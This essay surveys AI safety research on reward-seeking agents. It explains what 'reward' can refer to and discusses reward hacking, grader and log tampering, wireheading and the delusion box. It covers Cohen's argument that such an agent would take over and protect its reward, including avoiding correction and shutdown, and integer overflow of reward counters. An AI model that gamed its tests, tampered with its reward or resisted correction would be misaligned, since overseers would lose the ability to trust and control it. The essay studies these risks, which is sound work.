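# What a reward-seeking AI values when it values reward, and what it would do after takeover

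## What "reward" can refer to in a trained AI

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a grader scores the result with a number called the reward, and software adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. The grader may be a set of automatic tests, a second model that imitates human judgements, or a person. Each adjustment, or update, changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds to any input. Developers of large language models first train them on large amounts of text, then apply reinforcement learning to tasks such as programming, where results are easy to score.

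A model with this history might come to want reward. Here, "want" means that the AI picks actions for what it expects them to bring about, whether or not it feels anything. Researchers call an AI a reward-seeker when its beliefs about what earns reward guide its behaviour, and a terminal reward-seeker when it wants reward for its own sake. Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs might feign good behaviour during training, compares a terminal reward-seeker to an employee who values good performance reviews for their own sake, rather than as a means to a raise and a nicer house.

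A score takes several physical and mathematical forms between the grader and the changed weights, and a reward-seeking AI could want any of them. The one it wants is the referent of "reward." While humans run the grading and training, the differences between referents are hardly noticeable. They could matter a great deal after a takeover, when an AI has gained control that humans cannot reverse. A single machine might fully satisfy some of these wants, while others could use any amount of matter.

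### One coding episode

Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts invoices by date. It takes several dozen actions, reading files and drafting code, and then submits the program. The program passes seven of ten tests, and the grader, itself a few lines of code, returns the fraction passed, 0.7. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual reward function as "a computer program running on a nearby computer". It distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task its designers had in mind. In this example, the observed reward is 0.7 regardless of how the program handles real invoices.

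Next, the 0.7 travels as an electrical signal and is stored in memory as bits. The training software compares it with the scores of other attempts at the same task. If those averaged 0.5, this attempt scored 0.2 above the average, a margin called the advantage, and the software changes the weights to make this attempt's actions more likely. The software also writes 0.7 to a log for engineers, which the update doesn't use.

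*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as all the actions that share a reward, in this case the 0.7, so an episode need not match a single transcript. If the developers ask the model to review its own code afterwards and they score the review separately, the review is its own episode. Carlsmith instead defines the episode as the span of time beyond which training does not penalise a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Invoices that come out in the wrong order at a real company next month fall outside that span.

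One more quantity enters when rewards can arrive at several points. The return of an action is the sum of the rewards that follow it, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The invoice episode has a single reward, at the end, so without discounting (γ = 1) every action has a return of 0.7. If the grader also gave 0.1 for the first draft that ran without crashing, actions up to that point would have a return of 0.8, and later ones would still have 0.7. Each action has its own return, so two actions in one episode can have different returns.

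### Six things an AI could want

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) counts a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition deliberately leaves open what "reward" refers to. Meinke, a co-author, wrote in an online comment that he was making no claim about how a model conceives of reward, which might be as what the grader wants, as what will update its weights, or as the number in a particular memory location. The invoice episode allows a slightly finer division than these three.

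An AI that values reward could want the grader's good verdict, such as a passed test or a reviewer's approval. It could want the electrical signal that carries the score, whatever triggers it. It could want a high value in the stored counter, a memory location with a fixed number of bits, or in the log, which is another stored copy. It could want the return that follows its actions. It could want the number that the bits represent, which has no upper limit of its own. Or it could want reinforcement, the change to its weights that makes its present behaviour more likely in future.

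The difference between a score and reinforcement already affects how easily developers can satisfy a reward-seeking AI. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers give AIs some of what they want in exchange for good behaviour. Developers can easily satisfy an AI that wants a high score from a grader, because they don't have to change the deployed model. Satisfying an AI that wants reinforcement takes more work, because they have to compute a weight update, though they could run that update on a copy if the AI did not care which copy went on to do important work.

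"Reward" can refer to something that isn't anywhere in the machine. Carlsmith distinguishes an AI that cares about the output of a physical reward process from one that cares about something more abstract, such as what the graders of 2023 would have thought of an action taken in 2024. The first kind of AI has a clear reason to interfere with the process. Carlsmith finds it unclear what the second kind would do, since it has no process to interfere with, though he suspects it might seek power anyway. He calls the subject "extremely messy" and asks for experiments.

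### How the referents come apart

In ordinary training, the model can affect its reward only through the code it submits. Better code passes more tests, and the verdict, the signal, the counter, the return, the number and the reinforcement all rise together. Carlsmith expects the parts of the reward process to correlate so tightly during training that he mostly treats them as one thing. Six models that each valued a different one of these would write the same invoice program and get the same score, so the training update would not favour one value over another. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a similar ambiguity between reward and the world. An agent that receives a large reward as a sign that something pleased its makers may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

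If the model controls the machine, it can write a program that sorts nothing and just outputs the ten expected answers. All ten tests pass and all six referents rise, but the company gets a program that can't sort its invoices. The model can also replace the file of test results before the grader reads it, so that the grader reaches a good verdict on false evidence. It can rewrite the grader to return 1.0 for anything, which satisfies an AI that wants the signal or the counter, but not one that wants a real judgement of its work. Or it can let the unmodified grader return 0.7, then overwrite the stored copy with 1.0.

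At this point six models that were indistinguishable in training would do different things. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI that wants the reward value used in the training update to be high. If it found a bug that let it overwrite that value, it would do so even if the tests failed and the log showed a low reward. An AI that wanted a high reward in the log would edit the log and ignore the update, and an AI that wanted reinforcement could skip reward and edit its own weights.

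Researchers do not agree on all the names for these acts. Leo Gao's *Clarifying wireheading terminology* sorts them by the point of intervention. Outputting the expected answers is specification gaming, or reward hacking. Swapping the results file is tampering with the input to the reward function, and rewriting the grader is tampering with the function itself. Only setting the reward signal directly, for instance by "setting the reward register", counts as wireheading. Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" for interference with the reward function or its inputs, but not for gaming a flawed function that is left intact. They note that others use "wireheading" for an attack on the reward program or its output. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading more broadly, as any manipulation of the measurement process, and treats it as one kind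 of reward hacking.

The word "wireheading" goes back to work on rats. Olds and Milner reported in 1954 that rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre quickly became addicted to pressing a button that stimulated it. According to Everitt and colleagues, the rats even forgot to eat and sleep. They were wireheading in the narrow sense of setting their own reward directly. Their behaviour also shows how hard it can be to identify what "reward" refers to, since we can't tell from the pressing alone whether a rat wanted the button, the current or the feeling.

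### What "more" would mean

If an AI controls the machine and already has the reward it wanted, whether it has any reason to keep acting depends on whether there could be more reward. "More" means something different for each thing "reward" can refer to.

| Referent | A higher level | A longer duration |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's good verdict | Ten tests of ten; warmer approval from a human | One good verdict after another |
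| Physical signal | A stronger signal, as far as the hardware can carry it | The signal stays on |
| Stored counter | A larger value, as far as the register can hold it | The value stays in place |
| Return | Larger rewards after an action | More rewarded steps before the episode ends |
| Numeric value | A larger number, and then one larger than that | The number persists, if persistence counts for anything |
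| Reinforcement | A bigger change to the weights | Repeated updates, or a change that lasts |

A want is saturable if it has a highest attainable level. A want for the invoice grader's verdict is saturable, because a program can pass at most ten out of ten tests. A want for the numeric value is the clearest case of one that is not saturable. The forum post *why just make an agent which cares only about binary rewards* describes how such a want could lead an AI to convert the universe into one huge floating-point unit, a circuit for arithmetic, to get an astronomical reward.

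An AI at the highest level may still have work to do. It can make the reward last longer, and it can make it more probable that the reward stays where it is. If xₜ is the level in period t and pₜ is the probability that the AI actually has that level then, its expected total over T periods is

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_T x_T

Capping reward at 1.0 limits x but not T, and p can still rise towards 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to expected reward per period, but an AI with nothing else to gain has no better use for its resources.

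The same forum post considers an AI that cares only about the probability that its reward is 1 rather than 0, so it has no interest in a larger number. It still has a reason to wirehead if that makes a 1 more likely. It would leave the reward function alone only as long as takeover offered worse odds than cooperation, so the post suggests that humans make takeover dangerous and cooperation safe.

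Duration depends on how far ahead the AI wants reward. Training pushes a model to get reward on the current episode, and Carlsmith thinks people assume too quickly that such a model would want to "maximize reward over all time". An AI that wants only on-episode reward places no value on the second period in the sum above. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* treats the two as rival outcomes of training. An AI that wants reward over many periods can still come close to saturation if each new reward counts for much less than the last. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described an AI that would get 99% of its maximum utility from its first reward token, 99% of the remainder from the second, and so on. After two tokens it has 99.99% of its maximum utility, so a risky plan to secure a thousand more is worth almost nothing to it.

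That passage reappears in Steven Byrnes's *Reward button alignment*, an essay about a cruder arrangement in which programmers wire the reward to a button on a wall and the AI comes to want them to press it. Byrnes suggests that an AI with power might force people to press the button repeatedly, settle for a robot pressing it, or build more buttons and connect them to itself. It would probably also want to wipe out most or all humans so that nobody could interfere. Repeated presses prolong the reward, and extra buttons increase it if the AI counts buttons, while killing humans only makes the reward more secure. Byrnes offers these as guesses, because it is hard to predict how a learned preference will extend to situations unlike those in training.

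His example also shows that a preference can be saturable and still take many resources to satisfy. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* contrasts AIs that need control of the whole world's resources with AIs that want reward or something close to it, many of which would be content with modest or trivial resources. A score of 1.0 on one task is saturable and takes few resources to achieve. A guarantee of that score forever is also saturable, since its probability can't exceed 1, but an AI could use a great many resources getting closer to certainty.

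### Two disputed assumptions

Asking what a reward-seeking AI would do after takeover assumes that the AI seeks reward for its own sake and that it has taken over. Researchers dispute both assumptions. Nobody has observed an AI after takeover, so any claim about what it would do then is an inference.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that the common training methods would not produce agents that mainly value reward. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. He thinks reward shapes a model's habits of thought without becoming its goal. He maintains this view in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, arguing that cheating by current models almost always consists of unintended solutions, such as hard-coded test answers,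 which is different from optimizing for reward. Carlsmith agrees that the structure of training does not settle whether models will value reward, but he finds it natural to favour the hypothesis that they will learn goals close to reward, because such goals lead to highly rewarded behaviour. Redwood Research takes the possibility seriously but calls it "far from certain".

There is now a fair amount of evidence that models attend to their graders, but it would not settle this dispute. Højmark and colleagues point out that their definition does not distinguish a model that wants approval as an end from one that wants it to protect some other goal. The two behave alike under supervision. After a takeover, only the first would still care about approval, but Højmark and colleagues observe that the approval it had been tracking is undefined when no grader is present.

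Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) is a much-discussed account of how a reward-driven AI might take over. She assumes that companies race ahead and take only basic precautions against takeover, but says these assumptions are a starting point for discussion, not her beliefs. An essay from Redwood Research argues that developers could remove much of the motive for takeover by reliably giving such an AI the reward it wants, since it would then rebel only if it trusted its own chances more than their promise. The essay expects this approach to fail eventually, when AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity.

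The two assumptions are also linked by the length of the episode. *Fitness-Seekers* notes that an AI rewarded after one short task has little chance of disempowering anyone before it is scored. An AI that regards its whole deployment as a single episode, however, has time to try. A reward-seeker that had taken over would therefore be more likely than the typical reward-seeker in training to treat its episode as long or to want reward beyond the episode, and so to care how long its reward lasts.

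## Formal models of agents that control their own reward

Theorists can study reward-seeking without settling whether training produces it. They define an agent that maximises reward, give it some way to control the source of that reward, and work out its best actions. The agents in these models plan far better than any real system, and the results apply only to an AI that seeks reward.

### AIXI and its bounded reward

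Much of this work builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* describes the setting as an exchange with a black box. The agent sends in actions, receives outputs, and has to guess the program that produces them. Each output consists of a reward and a percept, which is everything else the agent observes. AIXI considers every program that fits its history and weights each one by 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. No computer could carry out the full calculation, but theorists can use the definition to study what an agent would do if nothing limited its reasoning.

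Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), use a version in which every reward is a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest expected value of

w₀rₜ + w₁rₜ₊₁ + w₂rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the next reward, and the weights w determine how much rewards at different distances count. Ring and Orseau give a weight of 1 to rₜ and the m rewards after it, and 0 to all later rewards. The sum therefore contains m + 1 rewards of at most 1 each, so it can't exceed 100 if m is 99. But the window moves forward with the agent, so each step adds a new reward at the far end that the agent has not yet secured.

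In this formula, reward is part of the agent's input. A reward of 1 for useful work and a reward of 1 from a rewired sensor add the same amount to the sum. According to the forum entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau gave agents like AIXI a "delusion box", which sits between the world and the agent's senses. As part of each action, the agent writes a program for the box, which applies it to all input from the world. At first the program leaves the input unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would rewrite it. All four learn and plan the same way but value different things.

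| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which is part of its input | Sets its reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Replaces the world with a predictable sequence |
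| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many explanations of the world as possible | Avoids constant use of it |

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because a program it wrote itself can't teach it about the outside world, and the box would hide observations that could. The other three agents value something the box can produce.

The reinforcement-learning agent has to be confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r̄ the average reward the agent expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, since the reward is 1 if the box works. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even if the agent assumes it would get full reward in a world without a box. The first quantity is larger once

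P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it has to be about 91% sure. Raising the reward for honest work delays the switch, but only a reward of 1 at every step would remove the incentive to use the box.

Ring and Orseau compare this behaviour with human drug use, except that the reinforcement-learning agent can still see the world and reason about it, because it rewrites only the reward part of its input. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world.

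An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step can't get more, and in this first model it can't lose that reward either, because nothing can harm the agent. Ring and Orseau then moved the agent's program into the environment, where outside events could overwrite it. They compared the reinforcement-learning agent with a survival agent, which scores 1 while its program is the original and 0 otherwise. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The reinforcement-learning agent then gets 1 while its program is intact and 0 after it is replaced. These are the same scores the survival agent gets, so the two agents have the same best behaviour.

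Ring and Orseau prove this only for an agent that already knows its environment, though they expect a learning agent to eventually behave similarly. They call their results "statements" and "arguments" because not all of them have rigorous proofs. The model doesn't specify what the agent would have to do to survive. For a goal-seeking agent in the same position, they mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating, which would require very different amounts of resources.

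### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

The delusion box changes what the agent's reward depends on, but an agent could also change how its reward is calculated. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs as separate problems. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. In another, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving.

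They model both problems as simple grid games in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds. In the first game, one floor tile controls whether each diamond counts as +1 or −1, and another does the same for rocks. The agent can flip either setting by standing on its tile. A standard reinforcement-learning agent gets the most reward by setting both to +1 and collecting everything. In the second game, the reward function takes as input a view of only four squares near the agent and counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view, like taping pictures to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling all four squares with fakes and walking to the goal area.

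Tampering with inputs can also make reward last longer. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a training method meant to reduce reward hacking over many steps, includes a game in which an agent has to push a block into a hole. The agent gets 1 for each block that goes in and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when a camera detects a block entering the hole. If the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, the episode continues and the agent can collect the reward of 1 again.

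Everitt and colleagues note one exception to the incentive to tamper with a reward function. An agent gains nothing by changing a function that already gives the maximum reward in every state. This matches Ring and Orseau's threshold, where an agent that always receives 1 has no use for the box. After a takeover, an AI could create this situation by rewriting the function once, but it would still have a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old one. Everitt and colleagues also doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would keep increasingly capable agents from tampering, so they look for agents that wouldn't want to tamper.

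### Judging the future by present or future reward

Their first solution changes which reward function the agent uses when it compares plans. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed the idea in 2007 for agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. Write S for the state of the world and Θ for the settings of the reward function. Standing at step t, a standard agent tries to maximise

R(Sₜ₊₁; Θₜ₊₁) + R(Sₜ₊₂; Θₜ₊₂) + …

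It scores each future state with whatever settings will be in force by then. Schmidhuber's agent instead maximises

R(Sₜ₊₁; Θₜ) + R(Sₜ₊₂; Θₜ) + …

It scores every future state with the settings it has now.

Suppose the current settings give +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock, and the agent can reach one diamond and two rocks. It could push in the diamond and leave the settings alone, or it could change the rock setting to +1 and push in all three objects. Both agents predict the same final states for each plan, but they score them differently.

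| Plan | Score by future settings | Score by present settings |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Change the setting, then deliver everything | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

The standard agent changes the setting. Schmidhuber's agent knows that the new function would return 3, but it leaves the setting alone because a goal area full of rocks is a bad result under its current function.

One kind of reward-seeker wants whatever number its reward function will output. If it controlled the function, it could make every state score the maximum, and rocks and diamonds would then no longer matter to it. A second kind wants the things its function rewards, in this case moving diamonds, so it would keep moving them after a takeover.

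The second agent may still resist correction. If someone changes its settings tomorrow, it will start working towards something it doesn't value today. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take this into account when they plan from agents that ignore it. In a version of the grid game, the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks, and the agent gets the correct settings if it walks past a user. An agent that plans for the change avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, while one that ignores it makes no effort to avoid the user, gets the correction, and gathers diamonds as intended.

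These conclusions also assume that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, an agent might edit it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The function must also score states of the world, not the settings themselves. An AI that wanted a particular setting for its own sake would violate this condition.

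An agent that judges outcomes by its present reward function may still tamper with the function's inputs, since an unchanged function can still count fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens still believes that the goal area is empty. Hibbard's approach needs an agent with an accurate model of its environment. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* responds that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent could exploit the function's mistakes.

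### The box and the camera

In the models so far, the agent's designers specify what it maximises. Cohen and colleagues analyse an agent that must learn its goal from its observations. Michael Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. He imagines a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera films the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Cohen assumes the box measures the world perfectly so that any failure must come from something other than the measure.

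The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. Reward might equal the number on the box or the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the box is further from the agent's computation than the camera is. Both models fit every reward the agent has received, as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

The agent can test whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera reads by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4, the paper shows 0.9, and the agent receives 0.9, then its reward isn't the number on the box. The agent can't rule out the camera's reading this way, because the reward always comes through the camera. It therefore learns that it can get full reward by controlling what the camera sees, however good or bad the world is.

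Other candidates for what counts as reward are even closer to the agent, such as the number that travels down a wire after the software has read it. Similar tests could distinguish these from the camera's reading, so an agent that kept experimenting might come to locate reward deeper and deeper in its own hardware.

In the interview, Cohen gives six assumptions behind the argument:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
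2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information, so it runs a test when the answer is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the box explanation as far more plausible than the camera explanation.
4. Testing the two explanations costs it relatively little.
5. Its available actions are varied enough that some course of action would let it take over and secure its reward.
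6. It can probably beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to test the explanations and adopt the camera explanation. The last two make this dangerous for people, who would want to stop the agent and would probably fail. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen claims that if all six hold, an advanced agent planning over the long term in an unknown environment would cause everyone to die. He puts the probability of such a catastrophe above 35%.

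### Why a capped reward could still take unlimited resources

The camera can't report a number higher than 1, so an agent that has covered it with a sheet of paper saying "1" already has the highest possible reward. When an interviewer suggested that the agent could just seal off its surroundings and keep people away from the paper, Cohen replied, "But what if a comet comes?" The agent can always make it a little more likely that the reward will stay at 1.

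He gives the example of an agent that can raise the probability of keeping maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. Suppose that failure would cost it the entire million years. The improvement is then worth

(10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷) × 1,000,000 years = 0.9 years of full reward

An agent that simply adds up expected reward would make this improvement if it had nothing better to do. When the hosts of Hear This Idea asked about the energy this would take, Cohen answered that people intuitively feel that using energy is bad, but that it is unclear how to build this intuition into an agent. He expects the agent to direct all available resources towards protecting its reward. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would then outcompete humans for energy and leave none for growing food.

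The gains from extra protection shrink quickly, however. The next tenfold reduction in risk adds only 0.09 years of reward, and all later reductions together add less than 0.01. An agent with even a slight reason to conserve resources would eventually stop, and a very small concession could be enough to get an agent to forgo the last few improvements. Cohen's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the agent having no reason to conserve resources.

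It also depends on new defences continuing to make the agent safer. Cohen says that an agent almost certain of lasting reward would become wary of actions that have never been tried, such as taking its own computer apart. The same wariness could make the agent avoid enormous, untested defence projects, although he doesn't draw that conclusion. Ring and Orseau describe an extreme case in which the environment deletes their survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. The agent may eventually stop taking that action for good, even if the action later becomes harmless. A desire to survive can therefore lead an agent to do less as well as more, and neither model includes estimates of the real risks that would determine which happens.

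One of the interviewers asked whether the camera mattered, since an agent that cared about the box might also fear interference. Cohen agreed that such an agent might seek power to make sure things went well. But the box measures how good the world is, so keeping its number high would by definition mean keeping the world good. An agent that cares about the camera doesn't have this reason to look after anyone.

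### Objections to the assumptions

Cohen accepts that some agents would never take the camera explanation seriously. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a theory in which a computer on Earth simulates the game and someone could interfere with it. A rational agent wouldn't spend time testing the second theory, which would also be hard to test through chess moves. Cohen thinks this protection weakens when an agent's work already requires it to understand computers, cameras and infrastructure. Such an agent can represent the camera as the source of its reward with little added complexity.

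Developers might try to teach the agent that reward isn't simply what the camera sees. An interviewer suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen imagined a button that developers press to mark a reward as invalid. The agent could then conclude that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This explanation fits all the training data and is slightly more complicated than the original. Cohen thinks enough measures of this kind might make the camera explanation too complicated for the agent to consider, and he would like to see research on it.

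A short time horizon is a more serious obstacle to the argument. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would lose much of what it values by running experiments, and Cohen has trouble imagining an agent taking over the world in an hour. For such an agent, the tenfold reduction in risk from the earlier example would be worth about three thousandths of a second of reward. He warns that an agent rewarded for one hour might try to break the clock that ends the hour, so developers should ask how long breaking the clock would take, as well as how long a takeover would take.

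He has also proposed sealing the agent in a room with a human operator, so that it cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves. The agent would care only about reward received before the door opens. It might still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, but it would gain nothing from plans that continued outside. If the engineering worked, no available action would lead to a takeover, and the fifth assumption would fail.

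Cohen has designed another agent that violates the second assumption. It considers many models of the world that fit its experience and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst result. For a radically new plan, such as seizing control of its own reward, at least one of these models is likely to predict disaster, so the agent sticks to familiar actions. Cohen takes this as evidence that agents don't have to satisfy the assumption, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do, unless developers deliberately avoid building them.

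The interviewers also wondered whether several equally capable agents would restrain one another. Cohen expects them to cooperate, because a defence against comets would protect all their rewards. Weaker agents assigned to supervise a stronger one could accept its offer of maximal reward forever. Developers could instead give two agents opposite goals, so that one wanted a reward to be 1 and the other 0. Cohen thinks this would be unstable, because either agent might gain an advantage, for instance by winning the trust of the humans they both relied on.

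Human evolution is a possible counterexample to the first two assumptions. Natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, yet most people don't plan their lives around that. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can test traits only in real lives. Sperm banks, for example, haven't existed long enough to change human instincts. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a model of the world could test behaviour in imagined situations and correct it much sooner. His reply is a prediction about how well future training algorithms will select for reward. It doesn't resolve Turner's objection that trained models need not want reward at all.

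One of the interviewers objected that an agent clever enough to build a comet defence could more easily change its own code and set the memory cell that holds its reward to the maximum. Cohen agreed that this could be part of an optimal plan, but said it wouldn't be enough. People would notice that the agent had stopped doing its job and shut it down, perhaps the next day. To keep the cell at its maximum, the agent would also have to stop anyone from overwriting it or turning off the computer. In Cohen's account, the agent needs only one memory cell for the reward and uses everything else to protect that cell. All these models fix the range of reward in advance, so they don't address whether an agent would build a larger register to hold a higher number.

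## Physical signals and fixed counters, which have a maximum

A reward on a real computer has a maximum, because a wire can carry only so much voltage and a memory location holds a fixed number of bits. An AI that wanted the strongest possible signal, or the largest number one memory location can hold, could reach that maximum soon after it gained control of the machine.

If the reward signal travels on a digital line, the receiving circuit reads any voltage above a certain level as a 1, so raising the voltage further makes no difference. An analogue line can carry a range of voltages, up to that of its power supply. An AI could install a higher-voltage supply, but at some point the current would damage the components. An AI that cared only about the next moment might burn out its circuit for one very strong signal, while one that wanted the signal to last would stay below the damaging level.

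### What happens at the top of a counter

The forum post *Artificial intelligence wireheading* asks why a superintelligent agent wouldn't simply increase its own reward number in a loop. How high the loop could raise the number depends on the number format, the rule that assigns a value to each pattern of bits.

Eight bits have 2⁸ = 256 patterns, which usually stand for the numbers 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 needs a ninth bit, which ordinary hardware drops, so the counter goes back to 0 like an old car's odometer. An AI that kept adding 1 would cycle through all 256 values and average 127.5. It would get twice that average by writing 255 once and leaving it there.

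A signed 32-bit integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 at the top usually wraps it round to the bottom. At a million additions per second, an AI starting from zero would reach the top in about 36 minutes, and the next addition would give it the worst possible reading. If it kept adding, its average reading over a full cycle would be −0.5.

Training software usually stores rewards as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. A 32-bit float has 24 binary digits of precision, so it can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. When the AI adds 1 to 16,777,216, the hardware rounds the result back to 16,777,216. The loop would get stuck there after about 17 seconds, far below the largest finite value, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

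The AI could get further by doubling the number. Starting from 1, it would pass the largest finite value on the 128th doubling, and the hardware would then store infinity. Infinity counts as greater than every finite number, and adding 1 to it gives infinity again. Floating-point formats represent infinity as a bit pattern, so an AI that understood the format could write that pattern directly.

| Format | An AI that keeps adding 1 | An AI that writes the top value once |
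|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, unsigned | Falls from 255 to 0 and starts again | Stays at 255 |
| 32-bit signed integer | Falls from 2,147,483,647 to −2,147,483,648 | Stays at 2,147,483,647 |
| 32-bit float | Gets stuck at 16,777,216 | Stays at infinity |

A score of infinity would cause trouble for an AI that wanted reinforcement as well as a high counter, though it might not matter to one that wanted only the high counter. If one attempt scores infinity, the average score is infinity too. That attempt's advantage, which is its score minus the average, is then infinity minus infinity, which gives the error value "not a number". Unless the software checks for this, the update could spread the error through the weights and ruin the model.

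Infinity could also distort the AI's planning. A 50% chance of infinity and a 99.9% chance of infinity both have an infinite expected value, so an AI that compared plans by expected value would have no reason to prefer the safer one. If the AI wanted a reading of 255 instead, the same chances would give expected values of 127.5 and about 254.7, so it would prefer the safer plan.

The highest reading also depends on the software that reads the memory. If all 32 bits are 1, they stand for 4,294,967,295 as an unsigned integer, −1 as a signed integer, and "not a number" as a float. The grader's code in the invoice example limits the score to 1.0, but the register could hold a far larger number. An AI would write 1.0 if it wanted a perfect score, but infinity if it wanted the highest reading.

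*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which overflow earned a perfect score. In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies and varies the best-scoring candidates, to design software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. The software controlled the pressure on two drums attached to a braking cable and scored well if it put little force on the aircraft and pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it almost immediately found nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. These programs produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a landing with no strain.

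The landing programs had no representation of their own score, so none of them aimed to reach the limit of the number format. Selection favoured programs that overflowed it because a low number was good. Where a high number is good, overflow would penalise a program that kept adding, and selection would favour one that stopped at the maximum.

### Whether copies count

Suppose an AI has set its counter to 255, the maximum, and controls a factory that makes memory chips. If it wants that one counter to read as high as possible, the factory can't help. If it wants at least one counter somewhere to read 255, extra chips are useful as backups. If it wants the highest total across all counters, a thousand chips with one full counter each give a total of 255,000, and each additional chip adds 255. The AI could then use all the matter it could reach to make more chips, even though each counter has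 a maximum.

The invoice episode produces only one reward, so the highest reading and the total are the same number. An AI trained on such episodes could come to want either. The meaning of "that one counter" is also unclear, because software often puts the reward at a different address each time it runs. The AI would have to recognise its reward by its role, perhaps as the number that the training software uses. It would then have to decide whether a newly built counter that no training software uses is reward.

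In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes compares a reward button to an addictive drug. An addict gets nothing from a dose in someone else's blood, so the comparison suggests that an AI would value only counters connected to itself. This may not limit the AI much, because it can connect itself to more hardware.

A developer may also run many instances of one model at the same time. If each instance wants only its own counter at the maximum, a single memory chip could satisfy all of them, since a million 32-bit counters take up only 4 megabytes. This would not hold if each instance also wanted the total to grow.

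How an AI counts time matters in a similar way. An AI that values each second spent at full reward gains nothing from a faster processor, but one that values each processor cycle spent at full reward has a reason to run faster and to find the energy to do so.

### Hackable rewards as a safety valve

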